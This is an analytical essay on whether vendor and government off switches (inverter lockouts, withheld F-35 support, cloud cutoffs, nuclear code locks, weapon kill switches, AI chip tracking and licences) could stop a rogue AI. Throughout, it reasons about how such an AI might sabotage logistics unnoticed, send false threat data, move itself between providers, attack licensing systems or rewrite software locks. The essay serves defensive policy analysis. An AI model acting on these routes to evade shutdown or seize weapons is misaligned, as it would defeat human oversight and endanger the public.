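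A longer blackout would affect the army through the civilian services it uses. Mobile phone masts have limited backup power, many fuel depots and railways need electricity to move supplies, and arms factories would stop. A base with a week's generator fuel would only be inconvenienced by a two-day blackout, but would have to compete with hospitals for fuel deliveries during a two-week one. An AI might gain more from a short blackout by timing it to coincide with an attack on military communications.

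Grid operators could also cut off a captured inverter maker, a defence that Ukraine's drone pilots lacked. A drone flying over Starlink needs the network the whole time, but an inverter can convert current without its maker. After separate cyberattacks on the wind companies Nordex and Deutsche Windtechnik in spring 2022, both cut their remote connections to wind farms, and the turbines kept running, as others had after the Viasat attack. Cutting off an inverter maker could work the same way if people did it early enough, but it would not remove malicious software that the inverters had already installed.

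### Cutting an AI's power

Having inverter makers shut down their devices would be a very poor way for humans to switch off an AI running in data centres, even though such an AI needs a great deal of electricity. A maker can choose which inverters to stop but not who loses electricity, because the shortfall lowers the frequency across the whole connected grid. Homes without generators might go dark while a data centre with its own backup kept running.

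A grid operator can instead disconnect a data centre at its substation, without an inverter maker's help. Most other customers would keep their power, but the data centre could run on generators until its fuel ran out, and the AI might also be running elsewhere. People would have to find every site and stop fuel deliveries, which is a job for governments and police more than for a vendor.

Inverter makers might be more useful against an AI that had already lost grid power. If it tried to run a data centre or recharge captured drones from solar panels and batteries, it would need inverters, and a maker that could lock them remotely could interrupt the supply at that site alone. Deye's lockout affected households in much the same position. But the AI could keep its inverters disconnected from the internet, which was enough to keep Deye's inverters working, if BornCity is right.

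## Withdrawn support: the F-35, Iran's F-14s and military cloud services

No one has shown that they can remotely lock an F-35 fighter jet the way Deye locked its inverters. But most F-35 fleets depend on American parts, repairs and data, which the US could stop supplying. Withholding support takes weeks to years to ground a fleet, whereas the loss of Starlink disrupted Russian drones within a day. Withholding support would therefore be a poor way for an AI to paralyse an army suddenly or for humans to stop weapons that an AI had just taken.

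### The kill switch rumour of 2025

In early March 2025 the Trump administration suspended military aid and intelligence for Ukraine, and European newspapers began asking whether the United States could also switch off the F-35s it had sold to allies. *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours*, an article on the website of the jet's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, traces the idea to an unsubstantiated rumour on social media.

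Belgium's chief of defence, Frederik Vansina, said he had no indication that the F-35 could be shut down remotely. The Swiss defence ministry said nobody could block the jets by interfering with their electronics, and that Switzerland needed no consent to use them in its own defence. Lockheed Martin referred journalists to both statements. On 18 March the Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme said, "There is no kill switch." Breaking Defense (2025) noted that two allies had just said they were reconsidering their fighter plans. Gizmodo reported that Canada and Portugal were having second thoughts, though neither country had mentioned a kill switch.

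All of them had reasons to be reassuring. Lockheed Martin and the Pentagon wanted to keep their customers, and the Belgian and Swiss governments had to defend an expensive purchase. A buyer that cannot inspect all of the jet's software probably could not rule out a hidden function. Still, there is no evidence of one, and TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* argues that the US wouldn't need one.

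Lockheed Martin owns key technical data for the F-35 and limits what maintenance others may do. Many of the jet's electronic units come sealed, and buyers have to send them to designated facilities for repair because nobody in their own country knows how to fix them. Maintaining the stealth coating requires special equipment. Smuggled parts would be very hard to find, because even small components have to meet exacting tolerances.

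The jet also needs up-to-date files describing enemy radars and air defences. Its crew loads these before a flight, and the aircraft uses them to identify threats and plot a route that avoids them. An American centre programs and tests the files for allied customers, and US policy forbids those customers to run independent tests outside the continental United States. Britain asked for its own laboratory, but the US government refused in 2009. The files reach the jet through ALIS, a logistics network that also manages parts and maintenance. The Pentagon is replacing ALIS with a system called ODIN.

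Israel negotiated an exception that lets it fly its F-35s without ALIS, install its own software and do major maintenance at home, though it still needs parts from abroad.

Justin Bronk of the British think tank RUSI thought the debate focused on the wrong dependency. He wrote that a country that also relies on the US for targeting, long-range communications and munitions has a bigger problem than its F-35 data files.

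### How fast a fleet would decline

No operating F-35 fleet has lost American support, so any timetable for how long one could keep flying without it is an estimate. The United States expelled Turkey from the programme in 2019 for buying Russian air defence missiles, but Turkey had not yet taken its jets home.

In the first days, jets that were ready to fly would probably stay ready. The head of the F-35 programme had said they could fly for at least 30 days without ALIS, according to Fortune (2016). But in April 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, warned that problems with ALIS "could take the entire F-35 fleet offline". Later evidence suggests that crews can work around ALIS, at least for a while. According to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2020), faulty parts records led ALIS to signal that airworthy jets should stay on the ground,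 but squadron leaders sometimes flew them anyway.

The jets could become less likely to survive a mission before they lose the ability to fly. Their old threat files go out of date once the enemy moves its air defences or changes its radars, which might happen within days in an active war.

Over the following months, the main problem would be getting parts, which are scarce for the F-35 even with full support. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that between fiscal years 2021 and 2025, the share of time American F-35s could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67% to 44%, and the share of time they could perform all of them fell from 38% to 25%. The programme office blamed slow repairs and trouble obtaining parts. Users draw most of their spares from a shared global supply system, so a country that lost access might have few in its own warehouses.

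Suppose an ally has 40 jets and, at the American rate of 44%, can use about 18 at any time. The table shows two possible rates of decline in that number. In the slow case it halves every four years, roughly as the CIA's estimates for Iran's F-14s did in the early 1980s. In the fast case it halves every six months, an assumption meant to reflect the F-35's sealed electronics and thin stocks.

| Time since support ended | Usable jets, slow decline | Usable jets, fast decline |
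|---|---|---|
| One month | 17 | 16 |
| Six months | 16 | 9 |
| One year | 15 | 4 |
| Two years | 12 | 1 |
| Four years | 9 | 0 |

The fast case probably fits the F-35 better, but a real fleet would not decline so smoothly. Stored spares would delay the decline at first, and then a shortage of one critical part could ground many jets at once. Flying less would make the fleet last longer. Even in the fast case, most of the jets that were usable at the start would still be usable after a month.

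### The Dutch "jailbreak"

In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, suggested that Europeans might be able to get around American control of the software. "Just like your iPhone, you can jailbreak an F-35," he said in a radio podcast, as translated by TechSpot. Jailbreaking a phone means removing its maker's restrictions on what software it can run. Tuinman would not say how to do this to a fighter jet, and The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be ‘Jailbroken’* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot check the claim. Tuinman had good reason to sound confident because the F-35 is now the Netherlands' only fighter.

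He also argued, more modestly, that the F-35 was better than other fighters even without updates, and that the Americans needed European parts as well. He gave the engines as an example, saying the British made them, but they come from the American company Pratt & Whitney. Still, the dependence does run both ways. The British arms company BAE Systems, for example, supplies the American military and earned 42% of its revenue in the US in 2023, according to TWZ.

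A successful jailbreak might let the Dutch load their own threat files, but they would still have to collect and test the data. The jailbreak would not repair a sealed radar unit or produce a new canopy. An AI that had captured such jets might be much better than the Dutch air force at rewriting the software, but it would face the same shortage of parts.

### Iran's F-14s after 1979

Iran's F-14s show what can happen to a fleet that goes decades without its maker's support. The US delivered 79 of these fighters to the shah's government in the 1970s, with ten years of spare parts, according to The Space Review's *The last days of the Persian Cats*. The American technicians left after the 1979 revolution. Iranian students seized the US embassy that November, and President Jimmy Carter imposed sanctions partly meant to keep F-14 parts out of Iran.

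The CIA's May 1980 memorandum *Iran* predicted that at the current rate of deterioration, few if any F-14s would be airworthy after December. The prediction was badly wrong. Within days of the war with Iraq starting in September, a dozen or so F-14s were patrolling the border, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Persian Cats*. The CIA had extrapolated from a period when the new government was purging its pilots and barely using the jets. Once Iraq attacked, Iran released imprisoned pilots to fly and tried much harder to keep the aircraft working.

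Estimates of how many F-14s Iran kept working vary widely. Those for the early 1980s come from two more CIA studies, *Operational Status of Iranian Aircraft* (1984) and *Iran's Air Force* (1984), and from Smithsonian magazine, which drew heavily on Iranian pilots' memories. The National Interest's *How Iran Is Taking Ancient F-14 Tomcats and Making Them Better* gives a later estimate by the aviation writer Babak Taghvaee. The most recent estimate is by the historian Tom Cooper, in an NPR report published by Michigan Public, *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* (2026).

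| Date | Working F-14s | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 1980 | 30 of 76 | CIA |
| End of 1983 | 14 to 20 | CIA |
| July 1984 | 15 of 70 | CIA |
| 1984 | 40 | Smithsonian magazine |
| 1986 | 25 | Smithsonian magazine |
| October 2013 | More than 40 | The National Interest |
| Early 2026 | About 10 | Michigan Public |

The figures for 1984 differ by more than a factor of two. The CIA may have counted too few. For the 1983 figure, its analysts used satellite images and assumed that jets in shelters did not work because they saw no activity around them. The pilots, however, were defending their own record. "Working" can also mean anything from able to take off to ready for combat. The CIA's starting figure is also uncertain, because it came from an assumed readiness rate of 40%. Both sets of figures still show a decline over several years, with no sudden collapse.

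Lack of parts was only one cause. Smithsonian magazine puts more weight on a shortage of qualified mechanics, many of whom had left with the Americans or ended up in prison. The CIA also reported that ground crews sabotaged aircraft, partly out of resentment towards the pilots, forcing several F-14s to make emergency landings. A country that lost its supplier without a revolution would probably do better.

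### How Iran found parts

Iran used up its stockpile quickly and then stripped some F-14s to keep others flying. Even so, the number of working military aircraft rose slightly in late 1983. The CIA guessed that Iran had become better at reusing parts or was flying more jets with some of their systems broken.

Buying parts abroad was harder, because only the US and Iran flew the F-14. Iran could find tyres and seats for its American aircraft fairly easily, but the CIA described F-14 parts as "almost impossible to obtain". So from 1981 to 1985 a smuggling ring paid sailors and civilian employees to steal parts from a US Navy aircraft carrier, other ships and a supply depot, then shipped them to Iran through England. The Los Angeles Times' *Brothers Get Prison, Fines for Smuggling Stolen Jet Parts to Iran* (1987) puts their value at about $7 million and lists flight computers and missile components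 among them.

When the US retired its own F-14s in 2006, it was still worried that parts would be smuggled to Iran, so the Pentagon had the planes cut up instead of storing them in the desert.

Iran also copied parts. One of its air force commanders later said Iranian factories made everything the F-14 needed, but Iran Times doubted this because American authorities kept arresting people trying to smuggle F-14 parts to Iran.

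Some of the jets' weapons became unusable long before the jets did. The F-14's most advanced missile, the Phoenix, needed special batteries, and Iran stopped using it in 1986 when the batteries ran short. According to the CIA, few of the missiles worked properly even in 1984.

Neither Iran nor Iraq could count on replacing lost fighters, so both tended to hold them back. Iran used its F-14s mainly to guard places such as its oil terminal on Khark Island. The F-14s may still have shot down many aircraft. Iran claimed at least 160 victories, and The Space Review describes 55 of them as confirmed.

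Israeli air strikes in June 2025 and March 2026 probably destroyed the last of Iran's F-14s, though Cooper thinks some of the destroyed targets were wooden decoys. By then Iran had flown the jets for more than 45 years without American support.

An F-35 would probably not last nearly as long, because Iran began with ten years of spares and its jets did not need regular data files from the US. But the CIA's failed forecast is a reason to be cautious about predictions that F-35s would soon become useless, since a country at war might accept risks and improvise repairs that it would not allow in peacetime.

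### Satellite images and cloud storage

Suppliers can withdraw a digital service much faster than spare parts. Ukraine lost access to American-supplied satellite images on 6 March 2025, according to a military source cited in *Ukrainian forces lose access to Maxar satellite imagery via the US* (Haworth, Pshemyskiy and colleagues, 2025). It regained access about six days later.

The cutoff was also narrow. Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine’s access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025) reports that it affected only a portal where the US government shares purchased images with more than 55 partner countries. Maxar, which runs the portal, said its other customer programmes had not changed. Ukraine could still buy images directly from satellite companies, and its troops presumably kept the images they had already downloaded. A week-old image is still useful for locating a bridge or a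 fuel depot, but much less useful for finding a tank.

Ukraine came to rely more on European intelligence over the following months, but how much more is in dispute. In January 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said France supplied two-thirds of Ukraine's intelligence. A month earlier, Kyrylo Budanov, then the head of Ukrainian military intelligence, had said that Kyiv still depended critically on Washington for satellite images and missile warnings, according to Internazionale's *Macron says France now providing two thirds of intelligence to Ukraine* (2026). Both could be right if France supplied most of the material but not the few things hardest to replace. Euromaidan Press' *FT* reported that a western official had told the Financial Times that Ukraine could largely reduce its reliance on the US within months. If so, replacing the American service would have taken Ukraine about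 a year.

Microsoft's withdrawal of services from an Israeli military unit lasted much longer but may have achieved less. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store a huge collection of intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft announced a review nine days later. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled" a set of services, including cloud storage and AI, to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

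By then the unit had apparently moved the calls out of a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands. Sources told The Guardian that it did so within days of the August article and planned to put the data on Amazon's cloud, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon commented. If the sources are right, Microsoft's withdrawal probably did not interrupt the surveillance for long.

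A year later, in October 2026, the restrictions were reportedly making it harder to authenticate six recordings that US prosecutors wanted to use against a Gazan accused of taking part in the 7 October 2023 attacks, according to The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK*.

### What a slow lever would do for an AI

If a rogue AI took over the F-35's supply system and stopped every shipment of parts, air forces could still fly the next morning. The AI would have to keep control for months to ground most of the jets, whereas Viasat's attackers needed control only until their commands reached the modems. Those months would give humans a good chance to take back the warehouses and computers, or at least to share out the remaining parts by telephone. Controls that work by withholding support are therefore weak evidence for the chokepoint reading.

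However, a rogue AI could start undermining support before any open conflict. If it helped manage orders and repairs, it could send parts to the wrong places or underestimate how many a fleet would need. The readiness of American F-35s fell by 23 percentage points in four years without sabotage, so people might blame a further fall on the same problems. Nobody has reported such sabotage, and GAO audits the programme every year, but auditors looking for bad management might not recognise it.

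An AI inside the logistics network could also send false data. TWZ has warned that ALIS and its successor could carry bad information to the jets after a cyberattack. Several countries have built firewalls to protect their own data on the network. Squadron leaders who know their aircraft can ignore a false order to ground them, but a pilot is less likely to notice that a threat file omits an enemy radar.

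### What it would do against an AI

An F-35 needs a human pilot, so an AI could not fly one away on its own. Uncrewed combat aircraft may need similar support to the F-35, but humans who withheld it from captured ones would have to survive the first weeks, while the aircraft still worked. An AI that expected its aircraft to deteriorate might attack with all of them immediately, whereas Iran saved its F-14s because it expected a long war and could not replace them.

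In a longer conflict, withholding support could help humans considerably. Iran needed thieves inside the US Navy, shipping agents and some 120 foreign technicians to keep its American aircraft flying. An AI without capable robots would also need people to steal and fit parts, and the authorities could arrest some of them or persuade them to cooperate. That might take years, since the San Diego ring operated for at least four. Withholding munitions would work better than withholding spare parts, because an aircraft can fly with a worn component but each missile can be fired only once.

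Withdrawing cloud services would work faster against an AI that ran on rented servers, provided it had no warning. Unit 8200 had seven weeks between the newspaper article and the cutoff, and apparently needed only days to move its data. An AI that could copy itself to another provider might need hours. The provider would therefore have to cut off the AI before investigating, which companies are reluctant to do to a paying customer who may be innocent.

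## Locks built in on purpose: nuclear weapons, tanks and AI chips

American nuclear weapons contain locks designed solely to prevent unauthorized use. In 2014 Zittrain proposed similar locks for tanks, helicopters and anti-aircraft missiles, and American lawmakers have since considered controls on AI chips. Such locks could stop someone who already has a weapon from using it, which vendor control must do to work as an off switch against a rogue AI. But each lock depends on a code or key that the AI might steal.

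### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. The Eisenhower administration had shared nuclear weapons with NATO allies, and the Kennedy administration wanted more assurance that nobody could use them without the president's consent, according to *Always/Never*, a piece from the US weapons laboratory Sandia about a documentary on nuclear weapons safety. Members of Congress who toured NATO bases in late 1960 had found allied aircraft carrying American bombs, guarded by little more than a lone American sentry. Sandia developed the locks in response.

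The government keeps most of the engineering secret. Early locks used short codes, while later ones use longer codes and disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses. With a six-digit code and ten guesses, for example, a thief has a 1 in 100,000 chance of opening the lock. Designers also put the lock deep inside the weapon so that nobody can simply wire around it.

The armed forces control the codes that unlock nuclear weapons, and the manufacturer has no part in releasing them. Crews do not have the codes in peacetime. If the president ordered a strike, military command centres would send crews the codes with the order. An AI that took over the manufacturer would therefore not be able to unlock the weapons. It would have to compromise the command system, where it might release the codes or withhold them from crews with a valid order.

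The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* chapter requires that a nuclear weapon always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never detonate otherwise. A lock helps meet the second requirement but makes the first harder to meet, because a crew with a genuine order but no code can't fire. For a long time, the US Navy didn't put these locks on its submarine missiles, partly because a submarine might lose contact with headquarters during a war.

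Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that until 1977 the Air Force set the launch-enabling codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the codes would not delay a launch. The Air Force denied ever using such a code. If Blair was right, the people responsible for the lock made it nearly useless because they worried more about being unable to fire than about an unauthorized launch. Officers commanding drones in a war might well do the same.

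The tension gets worse once fighting starts. War on the Rocks, a defence website, argues that no command system can be both flexible enough for war and tightly controlled enough to prevent unauthorised launches.

A permissive action link keeps a weapon locked by default, so a captor who jams every radio signal only ensures that it stays locked. This differs from a kill switch in the strict sense, which requires someone to send a command to stop the weapon.

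When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine, but Moscow controlled the codes that unlocked them. Ukrainian engineers had built some of the missiles and might have bypassed the locks given enough time. Nobody found out how long they would have needed, because Ukraine had given up all the warheads by 1996.

### Zittrain's case for kill switches

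In June 2014 the insurgent group ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, along with enough American-supplied equipment for three army divisions. ISIS paraded the equipment and then used it to take the Mosul Dam from Kurdish forces. The US responded with air strikes, some of them on vehicles it had supplied, and sent more weapons to the Kurds.

Zittrain thought there should be a way to switch such weapons off. In Scientific American's *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*, he pointed out that iPhone thefts had fallen sharply after Apple let owners disable stolen phones. He suggested that a tank or missile could stop working after a set date unless it received a coded renewal signal from a satellite. Renewals would arrive automatically unless someone had stolen the weapon. He called this a kill switch, although it works by withholding permission and needs no shutdown command.

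Zittrain saw three possible holders of the switch. The army that received the weapons could hold it, so that Iraq's government, for example, could disable weapons ISIS had taken from it. The country that supplied the weapons could hold it, which he said would turn weapons into a service. Or the UN Security Council could hold it and would have to vote before anyone could use it. He expected China or Russia to veto most proposals to use the switch, but thought the council might agree to use it against a group like ISIS.

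The Security Council is an unlikely holder, but requiring several holders to agree would make a switch harder for an AI to seize. Suppose five organisations each hold part of a key, any three can use it together, and an AI has a 10% chance of compromising each. If those chances are independent, the AI has less than a 1% chance of compromising at least three. They may not be independent, since all five organisations' computers could have the same flaw. Humans would also be slower to act, because three organisations would have to agree that an AI had taken the weapons before using the key.

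Zittrain himself worried that a switch might fail when needed or, worse, stop a weapon that its rightful owner was using. He noted that tanks start without a key because soldiers can lose keys on a battlefield. He also worried that governments would hand out more weapons if they believed they could disable them later. If captors could then easily bypass the switches, the world would be worse off than before.

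### Would the locks hold?

Zittrain addressed the most obvious objection, hacking, in an interview for Popular Science's *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?* He said that if the switch used an expiring code, an enemy could not hack it to disable a weapon still in its owner's hands. At most, a hacker could keep a weapon working past its expiry date.

That is true of forged renewals, but an enemy can also block real ones. The attackers who hijacked Viasat's management system sent genuine commands, whereas an AI that seized the computers that issue renewals would only have to stop issuing renewals.

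| | If no message arrives | An intruder with the code or key can | An intruder who blocks messages can |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kill switch** | The weapon keeps working | Stop the weapon | Prevent a shutdown |
| **Renewal code** | The weapon stops when its code expires | Keep a captured weapon working | Stop the weapon when its code expires |
| **Permissive action link** | The weapon stays locked | Unlock the weapon | Keep the weapon locked |

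A shorter renewal period disarms a captor sooner, but it also gives the owner less time to restore the renewal service if an intruder blocks it. ISIS took the Mosul Dam about eight weeks after it took the city. If the captured equipment had needed a new code every 90 days, with expiry dates spread evenly, about 60% of it would have stopped working by then. With 30-day codes, all of it would have. But if an intruder had blocked renewals for the Iraqi army's remaining tanks, those would have stopped on the same schedule.

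Unlike the captor, an army that still had the secret key could generate codes on a spare computer and deliver them by radio or by hand. To disarm that army, an AI would therefore have to block the satellite signal and also either destroy every copy of the key or interfere with deliveries to hundreds of units.

Someone who captures a weapon can also try to remove its lock. Zittrain conceded that hackers often regard physical possession as "game over", but argued that a lock could still be worthwhile if breaking it took enough time and effort. Schneier (2014) drew attention to the proposal in *Kill Switches for Weapons*, but many readers of his blog were unconvinced. One predicted that a switch would work once, as a surprise, before enemies learned to remove it. Another asked what would power the clock in a missile that might spend twenty years in a bunker without a battery.

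The same reader criticized a related idea Zittrain mentioned, which was to give Syrian rebels Stinger anti-aircraft missiles that would work only in Syria. The missiles would use GPS to check their location, but anyone can buy a GPS jammer. If the missile refused to fire without a signal, the Syrian government could disarm the rebels by jamming it. If it fired anyway, a terrorist with a jammer could use it anywhere.

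Locks are probably most practical on weapons that need complicated software to work. A mechanic may be able to bypass an electronic lock on a cannon, whose firing mechanism is fairly simple, but would find it much harder to replace a fighter jet's flight software. Zittrain also thought switches made more sense for advanced equipment and did not expect them to do much about small arms.

A rogue AI might be better or worse than ISIS at removing locks. If it captured drones over a network, it would need people or robots nearby to open them up. But if the lock were only a check in the drone's software, an AI that controlled the software might delete the check. A lock meant to stop an AI would have to use separate hardware that physically prevents the weapon from firing or flying.

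Zittrain expected many buyers to go elsewhere if the US could switch off the weapons it sold, though some might have no other willing supplier. To address buyers' distrust, he proposed telling them about the switch. He argued that they may already suspect secret switches, and an open agreement would at least tell them the conditions for using one.

Experts interviewed by De Luce (2011), in *High-tech weapons sow fears of chip sabotage*, said that a remote switch would be expensive and complicated to design, and that few arms makers would want such a weak point in their products. One warned that an enemy who captured the weapon might learn its design secrets. Zittrain's best reply is that adding a switch would be a smaller change for weapons that already rely on communications, such as drones. These are also among the weapons a rogue AI could most easily use.

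Armies already have a cheaper alternative, blowing up their equipment before the enemy arrives, and several of Schneier's readers preferred it. But it depends on soldiers having the time and discipline, and the divisions that fled Mosul left their equipment behind. It also wouldn't help if an AI took control of a weapon and nobody nearby noticed.

### Stories about hidden switches

De Luce's experts knew of no evidence that any country had put remote kill switches in non-nuclear weapons, but stories about them persist. The best known is that France gave Britain secret codes to disable Argentina's French-made Exocet missiles during the 1982 Falklands War.

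The story comes mainly from a 2005 book by Ali Magoudi, who had been French president François Mitterrand's psychoanalyst. Magoudi wrote that Mitterrand told him Margaret Thatcher had demanded the codes and threatened to use nuclear weapons against Argentina. Mitterrand died before the book was published, and no public document confirms the account.

The war gives some reason to doubt the story. Thatcher's demand supposedly followed the Exocet strike on the destroyer HMS Sheffield on 4 May 1982, but Exocets also hit the supply ship Atlantic Conveyor on 25 May and the destroyer HMS Glamorgan on 12 June. If Britain had codes that could disable the missiles, it evidently did not use them in time. After launch, an Exocet finds its target with its own radar, without orders from the maker. France may have given Britain technical details that helped it jam or confuse that radar, and retellings could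 have turned those details into "codes".

A similar rumour spread after Syria's air defences failed to stop an Israeli air strike on a nuclear site in 2007. Bloggers speculated that chips in the radar contained a hidden back door. David Lindahl of the Swedish Defence Research Agency told De Luce that if there was no such switch, it would make sense for Israel to spread the rumour of one. An army that suspects its radar may use it less, so the rumour can do some damage even if no switch exists. A rogue AI could spread such rumours without taking over a vendor.

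### What the Pentagon requires of autonomous weapons

The US military's rules for autonomous weapons require much less than Zittrain proposed. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate a system's functions. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get further input from an operator. For weapons that use AI, the directive also applies the Pentagon's ethical principles, which call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways.

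Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. They check, among other things, whether the design minimises failures that could lead to a loss of control. The rules also call for cybersecurity and protection against tampering.

These requirements mainly address a weapon that malfunctions while its rightful operators are in charge. They do not oblige the Pentagon to give a vendor or distant headquarters a way to stop a weapon that someone else has captured. An operator's off button may not work if an AI controls the software that processes its signal.

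The limits on time and area may be more useful against a rogue AI, because a weapon can enforce them without a radio link. A separate timer could cut power to a drone's weapons after two hours unless an operator renewed permission. This would work like Zittrain's expiring code, but on a much shorter schedule. However, the directive lets designers enforce the limits in ordinary software, which a capable AI might rewrite.

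### Location checks and locks for AI chips

A lock on AI chips could stop the computers a rogue AI runs on, whatever weapons it had captured. The operating licences that the Center for a New American Security proposed would work much like Zittrain's renewal codes. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* describes a US lawmaker's 2025 proposal for chips with built-in location checks and restrictions on starting up. A chip that could not start without permission would be closer to a permissive action link.

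The Chip Security Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in May 2025, is mainly about smuggling. The US restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and the bill would help officials find out whether exported chips had ended up there. The bill did not require remote kill switches, but Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* quotes a press report that it left open the possibility of later measures that included them.

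The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025), a revised text, lists several ways to check on chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, an American company could certify that it still controlled its chips, or the chips could answer signals from a trusted server. Officials could also choose other methods.

The signal check relies on the speed of light, which limits a signal in optical fibre to about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore contacts a chip that is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away. The reply could arrive in as little as 3 milliseconds. If the chip were in Shenzhen in China, about 2,600 kilometres away, the reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away but can't make the reply arrive sooner. Another chip in Kuala Lumpur couldn't reply in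 the smuggled chip's place, provided each chip signs its replies with a secret key that nobody can copy.

A House committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes that version as giving the government up to a year after enactment to require the checks. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, complains that this is too slow and that the bill calls for periodic inspections but not surprise ones. Owners who know when inspectors are coming could move the evidence.

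By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chip exports. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. Congress had not passed the defence bill by 4 December, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century, so the measure will probably become law.

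### Nvidia's objection

In August 2025, Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used for advanced AI, wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that kill switches in chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It listed products that contain its chips, including medical scanners, air traffic radar and self-driving cars, and compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

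The company had commercial reasons to say this, since Chinese customers were unlikely to want chips that the US could turn off. It published the statement in English and Chinese after Chinese regulators summoned its executives over suspected tracking functions in its H20 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

Its argument is still a good one. A single command that could stop every Nvidia chip would give a rogue AI far greater reach than control of a drone maker. If the AI ran on those chips itself, it would be odd for it to use the command, since it would stop itself too. But if it could choose which chips to stop, it might spare its own and disable everyone else's.

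Nvidia's main historical example supports the objection less well. In 1993 the US government introduced the Clipper Chip, which encrypted phone calls but let officials obtain the keys. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze published its best-known flaw, which let users keep the encryption while blocking official access. A checksum meant to prevent this had only 65,536 possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. The flaw is better evidence that an AI might unlock its own chips than that it could shut down anyone else's.

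Nvidia also rejected the smartphone comparison, which Zittrain had used for tanks, because a phone's owner chooses to turn on its remote features. That difference matters less if the army that owns a weapon also controls its switch.

Nvidia has since become more willing to track its chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which it belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately responded, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

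On 30 November Nvidia said it would require companies outside the US that rent out AI computing power to use its Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, reports that the software checks the identity and location of chips and already covers more than 100,000 of them, but is neither a built-in GPS locator nor a remote shutdown system. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or whether customers must install the software on older equipment.

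### What chip tracking would do about a rogue AI

The Chip Security Act would not directly help much against a rogue AI. It covers exported chips, so an AI that escaped from an American company could keep running in American data centres. A location check also wouldn't detect a rogue AI using rented chips in an approved building, because it shows only where a chip is.

Tracking could still help people find the computers an AI was using. If investigators knew that the AI had rented a particular group of chips, they could use a reliable inventory to find the building, then cut the power or ask the owner to do it. This would be slower than a kill switch, but an intruder would gain much less by taking over the system. An AI that did so might hide its own chips or send police to the wrong address, but it could not use the system to shut down anyone else's chips.

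Operating licences would be a stronger tool for both officials and a rogue AI. Officials could refuse to renew the licences for the chips the AI was using, but if they didn't know which chips those were, they would have to stop renewing licences for a whole region or for everyone. The AI would have a strong reason to attack the licensing system first. Chips sold before the rules took effect would keep working without a licence. Nvidia sells millions of AI chips a year, so each year of delay leaves more computing power outside the system.

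### Last resorts

Without locks on the chips, people trying to stop an AI that had spread around the world would have only crude options. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examines three that one country could in principle use quickly and without others' consent: an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the earth, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue AI.

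Vermeer also worked on the exercise in which Smith and colleagues had participants respond to a cyberattack by rogue agents. He told Vox in *How to kill a rogue AI* that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without properly considering them. Vox points out that a rogue AI could copy itself to other data centres before anyone shut it down.

A nuclear weapon set off at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a very wide area. In 1962 the American test Starfish Prime set off a nuclear weapon about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. It knocked out some streetlights in Hawaii, roughly 1,400 kilometres away, and damaged several satellites. Using such a pulse against data centres would also hit hospitals, power grids and communications, and another nuclear power might mistake it for the start of a war. Shielded computers could survive,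 and an AI with copies on other continents would survive unless people set off more weapons there.

Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but no one can switch it all off. Thousands of companies run its networks, and hundreds of undersea cables connect them. Even a successful shutdown would leave AI copies running on local machines, and it would disrupt payments, hospitals and the people trying to coordinate a response.

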